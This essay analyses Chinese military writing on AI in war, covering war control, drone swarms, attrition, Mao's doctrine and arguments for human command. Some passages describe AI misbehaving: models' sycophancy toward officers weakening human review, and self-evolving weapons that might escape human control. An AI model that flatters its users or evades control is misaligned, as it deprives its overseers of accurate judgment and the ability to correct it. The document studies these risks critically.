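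The hope of predicting a war's course matters because of another PLA idea, war control. As Wang and Dotson explain, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* defines war control as the ability to regulate a war's intensity and scope precisely enough to achieve the state's aims. Under this doctrine, a war must not grow to the point where it threatens the country's survival, sets off simultaneous crises at home and abroad, fundamentally damages the economy or derails national development. Within these limits, PLA theorists consider careful escalation safe and useful.

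To use it safely, a commander has to control both sides. The PLA would direct its own forces and narrow the enemy's choices by striking its weapons and information systems. If the PLA sinks a patrol ship expecting the enemy to withdraw, and the enemy sends a fleet instead, the PLA has escalated the war without controlling it. Human commanders cannot reliably predict such reactions, and Wang and Dotson suggest that Li's algorithms appeal to PLA strategists because they might make war control practical. Wang and Dotson also report that some Western analysts find this line of Chinese thought overconfident and too theoretical.

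A 2020 article on the risks of military AI in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's own newspaper, warned that AI speeds up decisions, leaving the opponent less time to respond and more reason to strike first. An AI system built to control escalation could therefore make the opponent harder to control. It would work best if the opponent had time to think and believed it could safely wait, but much of the PLA's writing on speed is about taking that time away.

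### How AI comes to outweigh firepower

Wu Mingxi, a Chinese weapons researcher, wrote the fullest statement of the theory, a book published in Chinese in 2020 and in English as *Intelligent Warfare* in 2022. In more than 400 pages, he develops a theory of intelligentized war, applies it to strategy and tactics, and proposes criteria for evaluating military AI. Puranen and Kukkola rely partly on Wu to explain where intelligence superiority comes from.

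His cases include the tracking of Osama bin Laden, the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and the remote assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists. In each, a small amount of force had a large effect because the attacker knew where to aim it. An article on precision strikes in *PLA Daily* (2021) applies the same logic to ordinary firepower. In its account, algorithms will combine sensor reports with open sources, identify the core of an enemy's command system and predict how targets will move. For example, an army that fires 1,000 rounds and hits valuable targets with 2 per cent of them destroys 20 targets, while an army that fires 100 rounds and hits with 60 per cent destroys 60.

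AI could also offset an enemy's advantage in trained soldiers, because an army can copy software into a thousand drones without training a thousand pilots. Wu imagines both sides eventually fighting through virtual and unmanned systems, with far fewer deaths than in traditional war.

His cases are better evidence for the value of precise targeting than for a theory of how to win wars. The *PLA Daily* article credits American big-data analysis with finding bin Laden, but most public accounts give more weight to the years the CIA spent tracing his courier. Soleimani was travelling in a small convoy in Iraq, where American drones could fly freely. His death did not end the confrontation, and within days Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. An army of several hundred thousand people can replace commanders who are killed, and it can shoot at the enemy's sensors and drones.

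Some Chinese authors make more modest claims. Sun Bolin (2026), of the Chinese Association of Automation's expert committee, calls AI one of the important pillars of military strength. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), an American study of Chinese articles, found continuing debate about how AI and autonomy would affect war, but predicted that the PLA would adopt both while working out how to use them.

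### Learning from wars nobody has fought

The PLA's lack of combat experience also leaves its algorithms short of training data, a problem *PLA Daily*'s writers recognise. In Takagi's survey, several point out that machine learning usually needs labelled examples, but intercepted messages and reconnaissance images arrive without labels. Enemy deception mixes false data with true, and an army often can't check which is which. The writers also warn that current methods find correlations, which may be misleading when the data are incomplete. Methods that succeed at recognising speech or recommending products may not work in battle.

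Others reply that AI need not learn from past wars. They point to AlphaZero, which became stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo by playing against itself, without studying human games, and infer that military AI could likewise discover how to fight future wars without relying on human experience. They also cite ChatGPT, which became far more capable as its developers increased the model's size and training data, and they expect similar jumps in military AI. One compares the doubters to people who worried about horse manure in London's streets just before cars replaced horses.

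The reply that cites AlphaZero works for parts of war that engineers can simulate accurately, such as a missile's flight or a duel between two aircraft. But there is no trustworthy simulator for a whole campaign, which is also a problem for the comparison with AlphaGo. ChatGPT is an even less helpful example, because its developers trained it on an enormous store of human writing, and no comparable store of data exists on wars between great powers.

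### Copying and deceiving the winning algorithm

An algorithm may also be a poor foundation for a lasting advantage because an enemy can steal it. Software is easy to copy, so an army can equip a thousand drones with it cheaply, but a spy can copy it too. The enemy can then use the program and also test decoys against it until one works. A captured tank also reveals its weaknesses, but the enemy still has to build its own tanks to benefit from the design.

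Proponents can reasonably answer that theft matters less if the advantage comes from constant improvement. War on the Rocks describes the PLA's apparent goal as adapting its combination of weapons, sensors and networks faster than the adversary adapts its own. On this view, a stolen program may be out of date within months. The decisive asset is the organisation that keeps producing better versions, including its engineers, fresh data and computing power, so the army's lead would depend on much more than algorithms.

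A force can deceive recognition software without stealing anything, for example by hiding 20 launchers among 2,000 ordinary trucks. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but also mistakes 5 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It then reports 19 real launchers and 100 false ones, so only about one report in six is right. If a second sensor of the same quality makes its mistakes independently, and the system counts only the vehicles that both identify as launchers, it reports about 18 real launchers and five false ones, so 78 per cent of its reports are right. This improvement is the best argument for the data fusion that Li Wei and Zhao recommend.

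The enemy can undo most of the gain by fooling both sensors at once. If it adds 50 decoys with the right shape and heat, only a quarter of the reports are right. More computing doesn't solve the problem unless another kind of sensor can tell the decoys from real targets.

In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in Taiwan's navy journal, Chang Chih-wei writes that the PLA has rebuilt its wargames around data and the algorithm game. He believes that decision systems such as "Prophet" can fill gaps in the PLA's picture of the battlefield and so overcome the concealment Taiwan relies on to preserve its forces. He proposes that Taiwan pollute the data and deceive the software with tactical decoys, develop its own AI, and give commanders enough independence to keep making decisions under pressure. If he is right about the PLA's systems, concealment alone will protect Taiwan's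 ships less than it used to, and deception will become more important.

### Numbers and industry

The war in Ukraine is the recent conflict hardest to reconcile with the claim that algorithms decide wars. Russia invaded in 2022 with a much larger air force but, as Aita recounts, failed to win the control of the air it needed, and the fighting became a war of attrition. Both armies have used drones, satellite images and software to find targets, but they have still needed huge supplies of shells, drones and soldiers.

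During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model in which, when two forces aim at each other, the strength of each is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. To match its enemy, a force half the size needs units four times as good, and a force a third the size needs units nine times as good. Puranen and Kukkola cite Russian estimates that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. If only one side improved that much, it could match an otherwise equal enemy 2.2 to 3.9 times its size. If the enemy also improved and the advantage shrank to twofold, the smaller force could match an enemy only 1.4 times its size.

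The model also leaves out factories. Suppose an army with excellent software loses 100 drones a day and receives 50 new ones, while its enemy loses 200 and receives 250. The first army destroys two drones for every one it loses, but it eventually runs out. AI could help its factories too, but they would still need materials, machines and time.

Proponents can answer that Ukraine shows what happens when neither side achieves superiority. In Aita's account, Russia's air force suffered from old equipment, too little flying time, poor coordination and a shortage of precision weapons, so it was a poor test of intelligentized warfare. An army with intelligence superiority would try to paralyse the enemy's command before the size of the enemy's forces mattered, and it might also attack industry directly. Compton (2026), in *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age*, argues that AI and autonomous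 systems are shifting attention from tanks and aircraft towards critical points across society. The PLA would still have to achieve this superiority against an enemy that expects the attack, disperses its headquarters and has its own algorithms.

Takagi compares the boldest Chinese claims with those of Giulio Douhet, the Italian general who argued in the 1920s that bombers alone could break a nation's will. The comparison is especially apt because PLA writers modelled their term for intelligence superiority on 制空权, the Chinese title of Douhet's best-known book. No country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. Control of the air remained extremely valuable, as Russia's difficulties without it show, but armies still had to take and hold ground.

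## Wars fought by machines against machines

Some Chinese authors, such as Chen Hanghui in 2016, expect machines to do most of the fighting while people command from the rear. In a 2018 article cited by Iida, Li Fenglei and colleagues at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker, described machines as the main fighters (机器主战). Li's employer would profit from such a future, but army writers share the expectation. CNA surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 and found that the writers all agreed AI would reduce the need for people on the battlefield.

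Speed is only one of their reasons. Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng point out that machines can work in extreme heat and cold, under high pressure, without oxygen and despite radiation. Others in CNA's survey imagine weapons that hide in the deep sea near an important strait and wait for an order to attack.

The leadership supports part of this vision. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Party congress that the PLA should speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper then ran a series explaining the phrase to navy personnel. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), part of that series, described the advantages of such forces. But Xi was asking for more and better machines, which an army can have without handing most of the fighting to them.

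### From support to main force

Colonel Liu Xiaoguang of the PLA's Army Training Centre gives the clearest account of the stages in *The New Evolution of Warfare* (2023), which he wrote in English for a Hungarian military journal after attending a general staff course in Budapest. He expects unmanned operations to pass through three stages. A hypothetical attack on a mined and defended valley can illustrate them.

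In the first stage, people lead and machines assist. Soldiers advance up a valley while an operator steers a robot ahead of them to find mines. In the intermediate stage, the machines lead. Robots advance and fight mostly by themselves, while a few officers behind them step in at critical moments. Liu calls this human control limited and auxiliary "but critical". In the advanced stage, people only write the rules before the attack, deciding what the robots may shoot at and when to retreat. The robots then take the valley alone. Liu expects some crewed vehicles and aircraft to remain in every stage.

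Liu also describes three kinds of weapon. An automatic weapon has only the functions its designers gave it. An autonomous weapon can complete a whole task once someone has set its mode, and may perform much better than people expected. A self-evolving weapon learns from experience and improves itself with almost no human intervention. Liu warns that such weapons may escape human control and become "individuals with independent cognitive capabilities". He leaves the question of how to limit them for later.

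This warning undermines his own advanced stage. Rules written before a battle control a weapon only if the people who wrote them know what it can do. An officer might let a robot fire at any vehicle that attacks it, assuming the robot can recognise an attack only when it is hit. If the robot later learns to predict attacks from the way vehicles move, the same rule could permit it to shoot first.

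According to Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, China's delegation to United Nations talks in 2018 wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The weapons it described were close to Liu's final form. But its definition covered only weapons that act without any human control, evolve by learning, kill indiscriminately and cannot be switched off. A weapon had to meet all four criteria to be banned, so a self-evolving weapon with an off switch would remain legal.

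Liu's examples from real wars belong to the early stages. He describes a 2015 battle in Syria in which Russian forces used ten ground robots with support from artillery and drones, so it is hard to tell how much the robots contributed. His best evidence for machines that fight alone comes from DARPA contests in which algorithms beat human pilots in simulated air combat.

For now, the practical problem is getting crewed and unmanned weapons to work together. An article in PLA Daily (2023) says that robots must keep up with crewed vehicles over the same ground, and drones must come close to the speed, altitude and agility of the aircraft they accompany. They should also hold formation and avoid threats by themselves. The article says that current unmanned weapons have little autonomy, so they depend on the crews beside them. A pilot who has to steer four drones while dodging missiles may fight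 worse than one flying without drones.

Chai Shan applies the same progression to air war in a September 2025 *PLA Daily* article, translated by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Chai writes that air war will "ultimately and inevitably" be intelligentized, The Washington Times (2026) reported. For now, stealth aircraft would attack from beyond visual range, and drone formations would extend the sensors and weapons of crewed planes. Later, unmanned aircraft would lead, adapting and coordinating among themselves under AI management. The Washington Times called the article an internal report, although *PLA Daily* had published it. Chai writes often for *PLA Daily*, but the author's affiliation is unclear, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air*.

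It is difficult to check how far the PLA has moved in this direction. China's display of the GJ-11 stealth drone at its September 2025 parade prompted Aita (2025) to ask, in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, how teams of crewed and unmanned aircraft would change air battles. But as Kania notes, nobody can tell from a weapon's appearance whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled. In 2020 she found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon".

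### Numbers, cost and replacement

On 21 July 2021, PLA Daily published an article by Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong on how to win such fights. They compare unmanned operations to a spear and counter-unmanned operations to a shield, and interpret the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh as a contest between the two. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defences and ground troops with reconnaissance, strike and suicide drones. Armenia replied with its own drones, mobile anti-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

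Their case for the spear is partly about cost. They put the price of an American Predator drone at about $3 million and that of an F-22 fighter at about $123 million, so one fighter costs as much as 41 Predators. An attacker that lost 20 Predators while destroying one F-22 on the ground would lose $60 million worth of drones and inflict a loss of $123 million. The F-22's owner may also lose a pilot, who takes years to replace.

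This comparison overstates the drone's advantage, because a defender usually spends missiles, not fighters, on drones. If a missile costs $1 million (a hypothetical price) and the defender needs two to shoot down a Predator, the defender still spends $1 million less than the Predator is worth. The attacker gains when its drones cost less than the missiles that stop them. Two of these missiles cost about 67 times as much as a $30,000 drone. Even then, spending $2 million is worthwhile if it saves a $123 million fighter.

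Yang and Gao also argue that defence costs far more than attack because a defender can't easily tell where drones will come from or what they have been sent to do. It therefore has to run a whole system of radars, interceptors and electronic warfare. Their argument is plausible, but they don't say how much the system costs, and it would also protect against crewed aircraft and missiles.

A swarm can overwhelm a defence regardless of cost. If a battery has 24 missiles ready and 40 drones arrive together, at least 16 get through. In a 2019 *PLA Daily* article that Iida cites, Chai Shan wrote that a swarm can lose some of its drones and still complete its mission, and that the drones cost less than conventional air-to-ground missiles. Yang and Gao propose sending swarms against swarms and attacking the motherships and communication links that hold the enemy's swarm together.

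Cheap drones can also do great damage to an economy. Li Xia (2020), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cites the September 2019 attack on two Saudi oil facilities, which cut output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half the country's production. At $60 a barrel, that is $342 million of oil a day. Li attributes the damage to ten low-end drones, but Saudi officials also displayed the wreckage of cruise missiles, so drones may not have caused all of it.

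In a long war, the rate of replacement can matter more than the size of the initial force. Suppose one army starts with 2,000 drones and receives 100 a day, while its enemy starts with 500 and receives 200 a day. If each loses a tenth of its drones every day, the first army shrinks towards 1,000 and the second grows towards 2,000, overtaking the first on the ninth day. In reality, the larger force would also inflict heavier losses, so the first army would do better early on and might win before the second could overtake it. One author in CNA's survey expects "wars of attrition of swarms", which assumes that neither side wins quickly.

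### Fighting without a link

A drone that depends on a distant operator becomes useless if the enemy cuts the connection, and dangerous if the enemy takes control of it. Liu recalls an attack by 13 drones on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, in which the defenders took control of six and shot down the other seven. Yang and Gao mention Iran's capture of an American stealth drone in 2011, reportedly by electronic deception.

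Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to remove people from the loop even when there is plenty of time to decide. For example, a remotely operated drone might attack the right target in nine missions out of ten when its link works, but in none when the link is jammed. An autonomous drone might attack the right target in seven missions out of ten with or without a link. The autonomous drone would attack the right target more often once jamming blocked the link on more than 22 per cent of missions. But in the other three missions out of ten it would hit the wrong target or none, with no operator to stop it.

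When both sides use autonomous weapons, a mistake by one side's weapons can trigger mistakes by the other's. The 2020 *PLA Daily* article on the risks of military AI also warned that accidents become more likely as several parties deploy such systems, because the battlefield becomes more complex. For example, one swarm might spread out to avoid a collision, and the other might classify this as the start of an attack. Testing each swarm separately would not reveal the danger, and neither army can test its swarm against the enemy's real software before the war.

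### What makes a side give in

A government can lose many machines without losing its will to fight. Losing 1,000 drones a day at $30,000 each would cost about $11 billion a year, less than 5 per cent of China's official defence budget for 2025. Yang and Gao expect cheap, sustained attacks to exhaust the defender's resources and wear down its will, but they don't explain why a government that can afford the losses would stop.

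Losing machines may also provoke less anger than losing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iida cites several Chinese authors, including Zhao Xiangang and Liu Xiaoxing, who warn that leaders may choose war more readily if they expect few casualties. CNA also found dissenters, who compare the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons and doubt that war will become more likely.

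Such a war might end with the loser surrendering once its machines are gone and its people are exposed. If its soldiers cannot stop the enemy's drones, further resistance only gets them killed. Neither Liu nor Yang and Gao describe this ending, but it follows from the idea of machines as the main fighters.

Something like this happened on a small scale near Kharkiv in 2025. According to the US Army's Modern War Institute, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position without sending in any soldiers. Explosive drones struck the position, a ground robot blew open its defences, and a second robot approached. The Fujian newspaper *Haixia Dushi Bao* (2025) reported Ukraine's claim that the robots captured Russian soldiers, and called it the first surrender of human troops to a robot force.

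The Russians at Kharkiv faced immediate death, whereas a government can often move to safety, call up more troops or wait for allies. The soldiers also needed someone on the Ukrainian side to recognise that they were giving up. In Liu's advanced stage, there might be no one watching, so the people who wrote the rules would have had to teach the machines beforehand to recognise surrender. Soldiers who don't trust the machines to stop shooting have less reason to surrender.

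The other possible ending is that people are drawn back into the fighting. The American writer Ferguson (2025) argues from history in *Ghost in the Machine* that when two technologically equal powers fight for survival, each keeps escalating until the war reaches a point "that only large quantities of humans can reconcile". Neither side can win with machines alone or accept defeat, so both eventually commit their populations.

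Ferguson's two conditions help show when each ending is more likely. A government that has lost its drones in a fight over a distant reef might well give in, because the reef isn't worth many lives, but one that expects to be destroyed has good reason to send soldiers once its machines are gone. The PLA measures itself against the United States, so it is reasonable to assume technological parity in the war it prepares for most. Whether that war would threaten either state's survival depends on what the two sides are fighting for and how far the war spreads.

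The war in Nagorno-Karabakh, Yang and Gao's main example, also depended on human soldiers. Drones destroyed much of Armenia's equipment, but thousands of soldiers died, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire only after Azerbaijani troops captured the hill town of Shusha.

Many Chinese authors propose ending the war by targeting the enemy's mind directly. Li Yi, writing in the *People's Daily* in 2020, describes the aim as weakening commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist. Chai instead wants to use deepfakes, viruses and "algorithmic fog" to cause a "cognitive collapse" of the enemy's air-war system. That might make the enemy's air force lose a battle, but its government could still refuse to make peace.

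A country that has replaced most of its soldiers with machines would be in a weak position if those machines were defeated. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* raises this problem with American planners in mind, but it applies equally to the PLA. If both sides lost their machines, the one that had kept more trained infantry could still take and hold ground.

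## People as the decisive factor: Mao, the Party and human command

The Chinese Communist Party's doctrine that people decide wars comes from "On Protracted War", a series of lectures Mao Zedong gave in 1938, ten months into the war against Japan. The Party later published the lectures in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. PLA authors still use the doctrine to explain why AI should assist commanders and not replace them.

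### What Mao meant by people

Mao was answering Chinese who thought the war with Japan was lost. They argued that China needed an army and an economy as strong as Japan's to reach a stalemate, and stronger ones to win, and that both were impossible. Mao called this the theory that "weapons decide everything". He replied that weapons are important but people are decisive, because war is also a contest of morale and because military and economic power is "necessarily wielded by people".

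Mao thought war depended on the will of whole populations, including Japan's, as well as on brave soldiers. He expected homesickness and war-weariness to weaken the Japanese army. He wanted the Party to mobilize the country by telling every soldier and civilian what the war was for, and he considered China's inferior weapons a problem secondary to this mobilization. He wanted commanders to show initiative, which he called "man's conscious dynamic role". He believed that drawing ideas from the facts, turning them into plans and acting on them distinguishes people from all other beings.

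Mao wrote that material conditions limit what commanders can achieve, however strong their will, and he attacked people who promised a quick victory. Much of his argument was about numbers. He estimated that Japan would need about 1.5 million men to take and link three key cities, in a country of 450 million, or one soldier for every 300 Chinese. Japan could therefore hold only the big cities, the railways and some of the plains, and guerrillas could use the rest. Even so, he thought China would need foreign support and changes inside Japan to recover its territory.

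The war's outcome fits the full argument better than the slogan. Mobilizing its people helped China avoid defeat for eight years while it tied down a large Japanese army, but other countries' weapons did much to win the war. Japan surrendered in 1945 after American victories in the Pacific, two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria.

The Party has good reasons to keep the doctrine. It explains how a poorly armed movement came to rule China, and it lets an army that measures itself against the United States believe that better American equipment need not decide a war. It also justifies the political officers who work alongside the PLA's commanders. Hsieh Yu-lin, a former Taiwanese battalion commander who surveyed PLA writing for Taiwan's air force journal, reports that a 2020 *PLA Daily* article by Fu Wanjuan listed the decisive role of people among the things intelligentized warfare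 would not change. Fu also listed the rule that the strong defeat the weak, which is consistent with the decisive role of people only if people are part of what makes an army strong.

The doctrine suits some of China's possible wars better than others. If the PLA invaded Taiwan, it would cross the sea with superior forces and hope for a quick victory, which is close to the position Mao ascribed to Japan.

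### Human command in the PLA's press

PLA authors began applying the doctrine to AI soon after AlphaGo's victories. In June 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the Go board to a battlefield in an article entitled "Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Commanders?" That October, a Party congress called for faster development of military AI. Zhang Fengpo quoted this call in "Military Intelligence Should Give Prominence to the Role of People", an article published on a Party website on 29 November.

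On Chen and Zhou's question, Kania found that Chinese defence experts at the time still believed that the "art of command", which takes creativity and ingenuity, could not be automated, "at least for the time being". Better technology could prove that belief wrong, but Mao's doctrine does not depend on the limits of current technology.

The best-known recent statement appeared in *PLA Daily* on 31 December 2024. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, the *PLA Daily* article presents AI as a tool for analysing data, running simulations and helping with plans. It recommends that "humans plan and AI executes", and that machines suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions.

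When humans plan and AI executes, people do their part before the fighting, and the machine may choose individual targets within the plan. When machines suggest and humans decide, an officer has to keep up with every suggestion. In the air-defence case, only the first arrangement could handle eight missiles at once. According to the article, even advanced missile-defence systems typically leave the final decision to human operators, which is the slower arrangement.

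Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 for key phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share giving the commander final authority grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent.

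Lim's phrase counts show that the army's leadership has authorized the same position for years, though they cannot measure what officers believe. The navy has also taught its personnel the limits of AI. Its newspaper's series explaining unmanned forces included an article by Zhang Long (2024), *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Can a machine show initiative?

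The philosophical argument for human command is that machines lack what Mao called the conscious dynamic role. The New Year's Eve article applies this argument to AI, which it describes as lacking self-awareness, unable to reflect on its own actions and confined to limits its algorithms set in advance. Its responses therefore often lack originality, whereas a human commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.

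The PLA's reaction to AlphaGo is hard to reconcile with the claim that originality requires self-awareness. Kania reports that PLA commentators valued AlphaGo's ability to invent tactics that surprised human players, and wanted similar systems to give troops harder and less predictable opponents in training. A program can evidently produce an original plan without self-awareness. Self-awareness might still matter for moral judgment or for knowing when to abandon a plan, but that is a separate argument.

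A narrower version of the argument is stronger. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that simulations lack the chaos of real combat, so a PLA that relies on tactics from algorithms could fail when American and allied forces do something unexpected. This is a reason to distrust an AI system in conditions it was not trained for. But PLA officers who have practised in scripted exercises and never fought a war may also cope badly with surprise.

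### Who answers for a mistake

The practical argument is about responsibility. According to a 2025 *PLA Daily* article quoted by Lim, only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Chinese legal scholars summarized by Hsieh raise the same problem. They argue that the rules of armed conflict assume human combatants, and that an intelligent weapon does not have that legal status. If a programming fault makes it attack the wrong target, the law does not settle whether the designer, the operator or the commander is to blame.

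This is a strong argument for having a responsible officer, but a weaker one for having that officer approve each strike. Armies already hold commanders responsible for minefields, which kill without further orders. They could likewise hold an officer responsible for the rules given to a drone swarm. An officer with three seconds to stop a launch may take the blame without having had a real chance to decide.

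Opaque software gives commanders another reason to keep the final decision. In a study of PLA writing reported by The Washington Times (2023), Josh Baughman of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute quoted two PLA researchers who called ChatGPT a "black-box model" and warned that nobody could guarantee it would not harm its users. Baughman found that the PLA wanted to be first to use generative AI widely on the battlefield, but would not do so until it could fully trust the technology. Its officers also feared that an enemy could penetrate their systems and turn them against the PLA.

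A human decision is a useful safeguard only if the human can spot the machine's errors. One obstacle is AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong. An article in *PLA Daily* called this a "severe threat" to military decisions, according to the South China Morning Post.

Suppose an officer and a program each misjudge one vehicle in five when deciding whether it is hostile. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about one vehicle in 25, and they disagree about nearly a third of the vehicles, which gives the officer a reason to look again. If the program always agrees with the officer, both are wrong about one vehicle in five, and there is never a disagreement to prompt a second look. The officer still makes the final decision, but the program's agreement has raised the officer's confidence without improving accuracy.

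### The Party and the gun

The political argument starts from another of Mao's rules from 1938, that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. The Party controls its officers by appointing, watching, promoting and dismissing them, but these methods don't work on software, which has no career to lose. Kania thought the PLA might find AI hard to adopt if anyone saw it as a challenge to the Party's authority. She gave the example of two chatbots that the Chinese company Tencent shut down in 2017 after they criticized the Party, which one of them called "corrupt and incompetent".

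Baughman found similar fears in the PLA, including that AI could help people who want to undermine Party rule. Chinese rules from 2023 require chatbots to support "socialist core values", but he warned that a system that must conform to the Party's version of the truth could give an army tainted information. For instance, a program trained to avoid criticizing the leadership might be less likely to report that a campaign the leadership ordered was failing.

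*PLA Daily* rarely makes the political argument openly. By Lim's count, its articles on human command use operational language, about commanders and battlefields, more than 20 times as often as the language of Party control. He cautions that the two overlap in a Party army, and that officers who defend the commander's authority may also be defending their profession against political interference. Outsiders may be right that Party control is the real motive, but they are mostly inferring it.

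The argument from Party control also requires less human involvement than the others. The Party needs to decide who may start a war, set its aims and switch the weapons off. If its leaders kept those powers and machines replaced every officer below them, the Party would still command the gun. Some leaders might prefer this arrangement because a machine cannot plot a coup, though they would then have to worry about the engineers who write and update the software.

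### Nuclear weapons and official promises

The Chinese government's most specific commitment to human control concerns nuclear weapons. The Star reported that when Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about using them. Both sides can easily accept this because no leader wants to give that power away, and it suits the Party's wish to keep the most serious decisions with its top leaders.

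The agreement covers the decision but not the preparation for it. A government could keep to its wording while AI interpreted the radar warning, estimated the number of incoming missiles and ranked the possible responses. A leader with a few minutes to choose would depend heavily on that work. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, human control helped because people doubted the system's warning.

A later official statement is broader but vaguer. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. Jiang warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he also said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control.

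That last commitment, on weapon systems, appears only in the English half of the ministry's bilingual text. In the Chinese half, Jiang says that people should lead military applications of AI (由人主导). Keeping every weapon under human control sounds stricter, since an army could claim to lead its machines by writing their rules in advance, but neither version defines control. Jiang was also criticizing the United States at the time, so his words are better evidence of how China wants to appear than of what the PLA will build.

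### What "people decide" rules out

Defenders of the doctrine can always reply that people design the machines. Mao's statement that power is necessarily wielded by people already implies this. On this view, the programmers of an autonomous swarm decide the outcome of a battle whether the swarm wins or loses. The doctrine is then compatible with any weapon and any result, including a war in which no officer gives an order after the first hour.

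Some PLA authors come close to this position. Hsieh cites a 2019 article that describes unmanned forces as essentially an extension of manned ones, even though they can carry out certain tasks on their own initiative. In a 2018 article, Li Shijiang expects the line between people and weapons to blur until it is hard to tell which is doing the work. If Li is right, no one could learn from a battle whether the people or the weapons had been decisive.

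The doctrine of human command rules something out only when it specifies who decides what, and when. A rule that an officer must approve every attack on a person would forbid many autonomous weapons. A rule that an officer must be able to stop any attack under way would allow those weapons but forbid a drone that keeps fighting after the enemy has jammed its link. A rule that the Central Military Commission decides when a war starts would allow almost everything the PLA wants to build. *PLA Daily*'s usual formula, that final authority belongs to the commander, could mean any of these.

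Mao's original argument implied that a better-armed invader could not hold a large, hostile country, but it depended on facts that AI might change. Japan ran short of soldiers because every garrison needed people. If one operator could supervise twenty patrol robots, 75,000 operators could run 1.5 million of them, and the robots would not get homesick as soldiers do. Mao also doubted that a small minority ruling by coercion could make full use of a country's strength, but a government with enough obedient machines would need fewer willing soldiers.

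Part of Mao's argument would survive even then. Robots need fuel, spare parts and repair crews, and an occupier usually wants the population to work as well as stay quiet. People's consent would matter less on the battlefield than it did in 1938, but perhaps just as much in the factories.

### Commanders who distrust their officers

Some PLA commanders hope that machines will give them a clearer view of the battlefield. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, then an army commander in the Northern Theater Command, wanted big data to make command more "scientific" and reduce the fog of war. Kania noted that distrust of subordinates may be another motive for relying on AI.

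The purges have strengthened this motive. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders. He also cites three American researchers, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests. They concluded that the leadership does not fully trust its chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

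*PLA Daily* gives almost no support to the idea of AI replacing weakened commanders, and Lim infers that if this is happening, the leadership is imposing it against the army's stated view. The procurement requests don't prove that it is happening, because an army that wanted machines only to advise human decision-makers would also buy decision-support software, and would buy more of it if its commanders were inexperienced. An observer could distinguish the two policies only when a commander rejected the software's advice and his superiors either backed or punished him.

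Replacing distrusted officers with AI also runs into a data problem. Suppose a brigade has 100 vehicles, of which 60 work, and its frightened commander reports 90. An attack planned by a program from such reports will give the brigade a mission it cannot carry out. The purge made the program attractive, but it also made officers' reports less reliable. Lim notes that the danger is smaller for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that recognize targets or track submarines. It is greatest for tools that would help leaders bypass their officers, because those tools depend on what the officers report.

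The leadership knows that units lie about their readiness and training. Disciplinary regulations issued by the Central Military Commission at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. *PLA Daily* often publishes articles about poor training data and, separately, about fabricated data. Yet Lim found no article that connected the fear of a purge with the quality of the data that military AI would use. The newspaper's writers may not have noticed the connection, or they may know that they cannot publish it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign.

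## Chinese sceptics: AI as an improvement, not a military revolution

Some Chinese authors who doubt that AI will transform war do not appeal to Mao. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong made the fullest case of this kind in 2020, in Peking University's *Journal of International Studies*. They accept that AI makes armies much more effective, and even that software may take over some combat decisions. But they deny that this amounts to a new stage of warfare, and they expect AI to make war between China and the United States less likely.

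Many officers hold a similar view. Iida found no PLA author who thought AI would have only a minor effect on war, and traced their disagreement over whether it would bring a new stage of warfare to different forecasts of AI progress. Those who expect AI to match or surpass human intelligence soon expect a wholly different kind of war, while those who expect gradual progress see continuity. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's Army Infantry College, for example, called intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare" in 2018. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020) likewise found PLA authors fitting AI into an existing plan to paralyse the enemy's information networks and then destroy its isolated units from long range.

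### A tool for processing data

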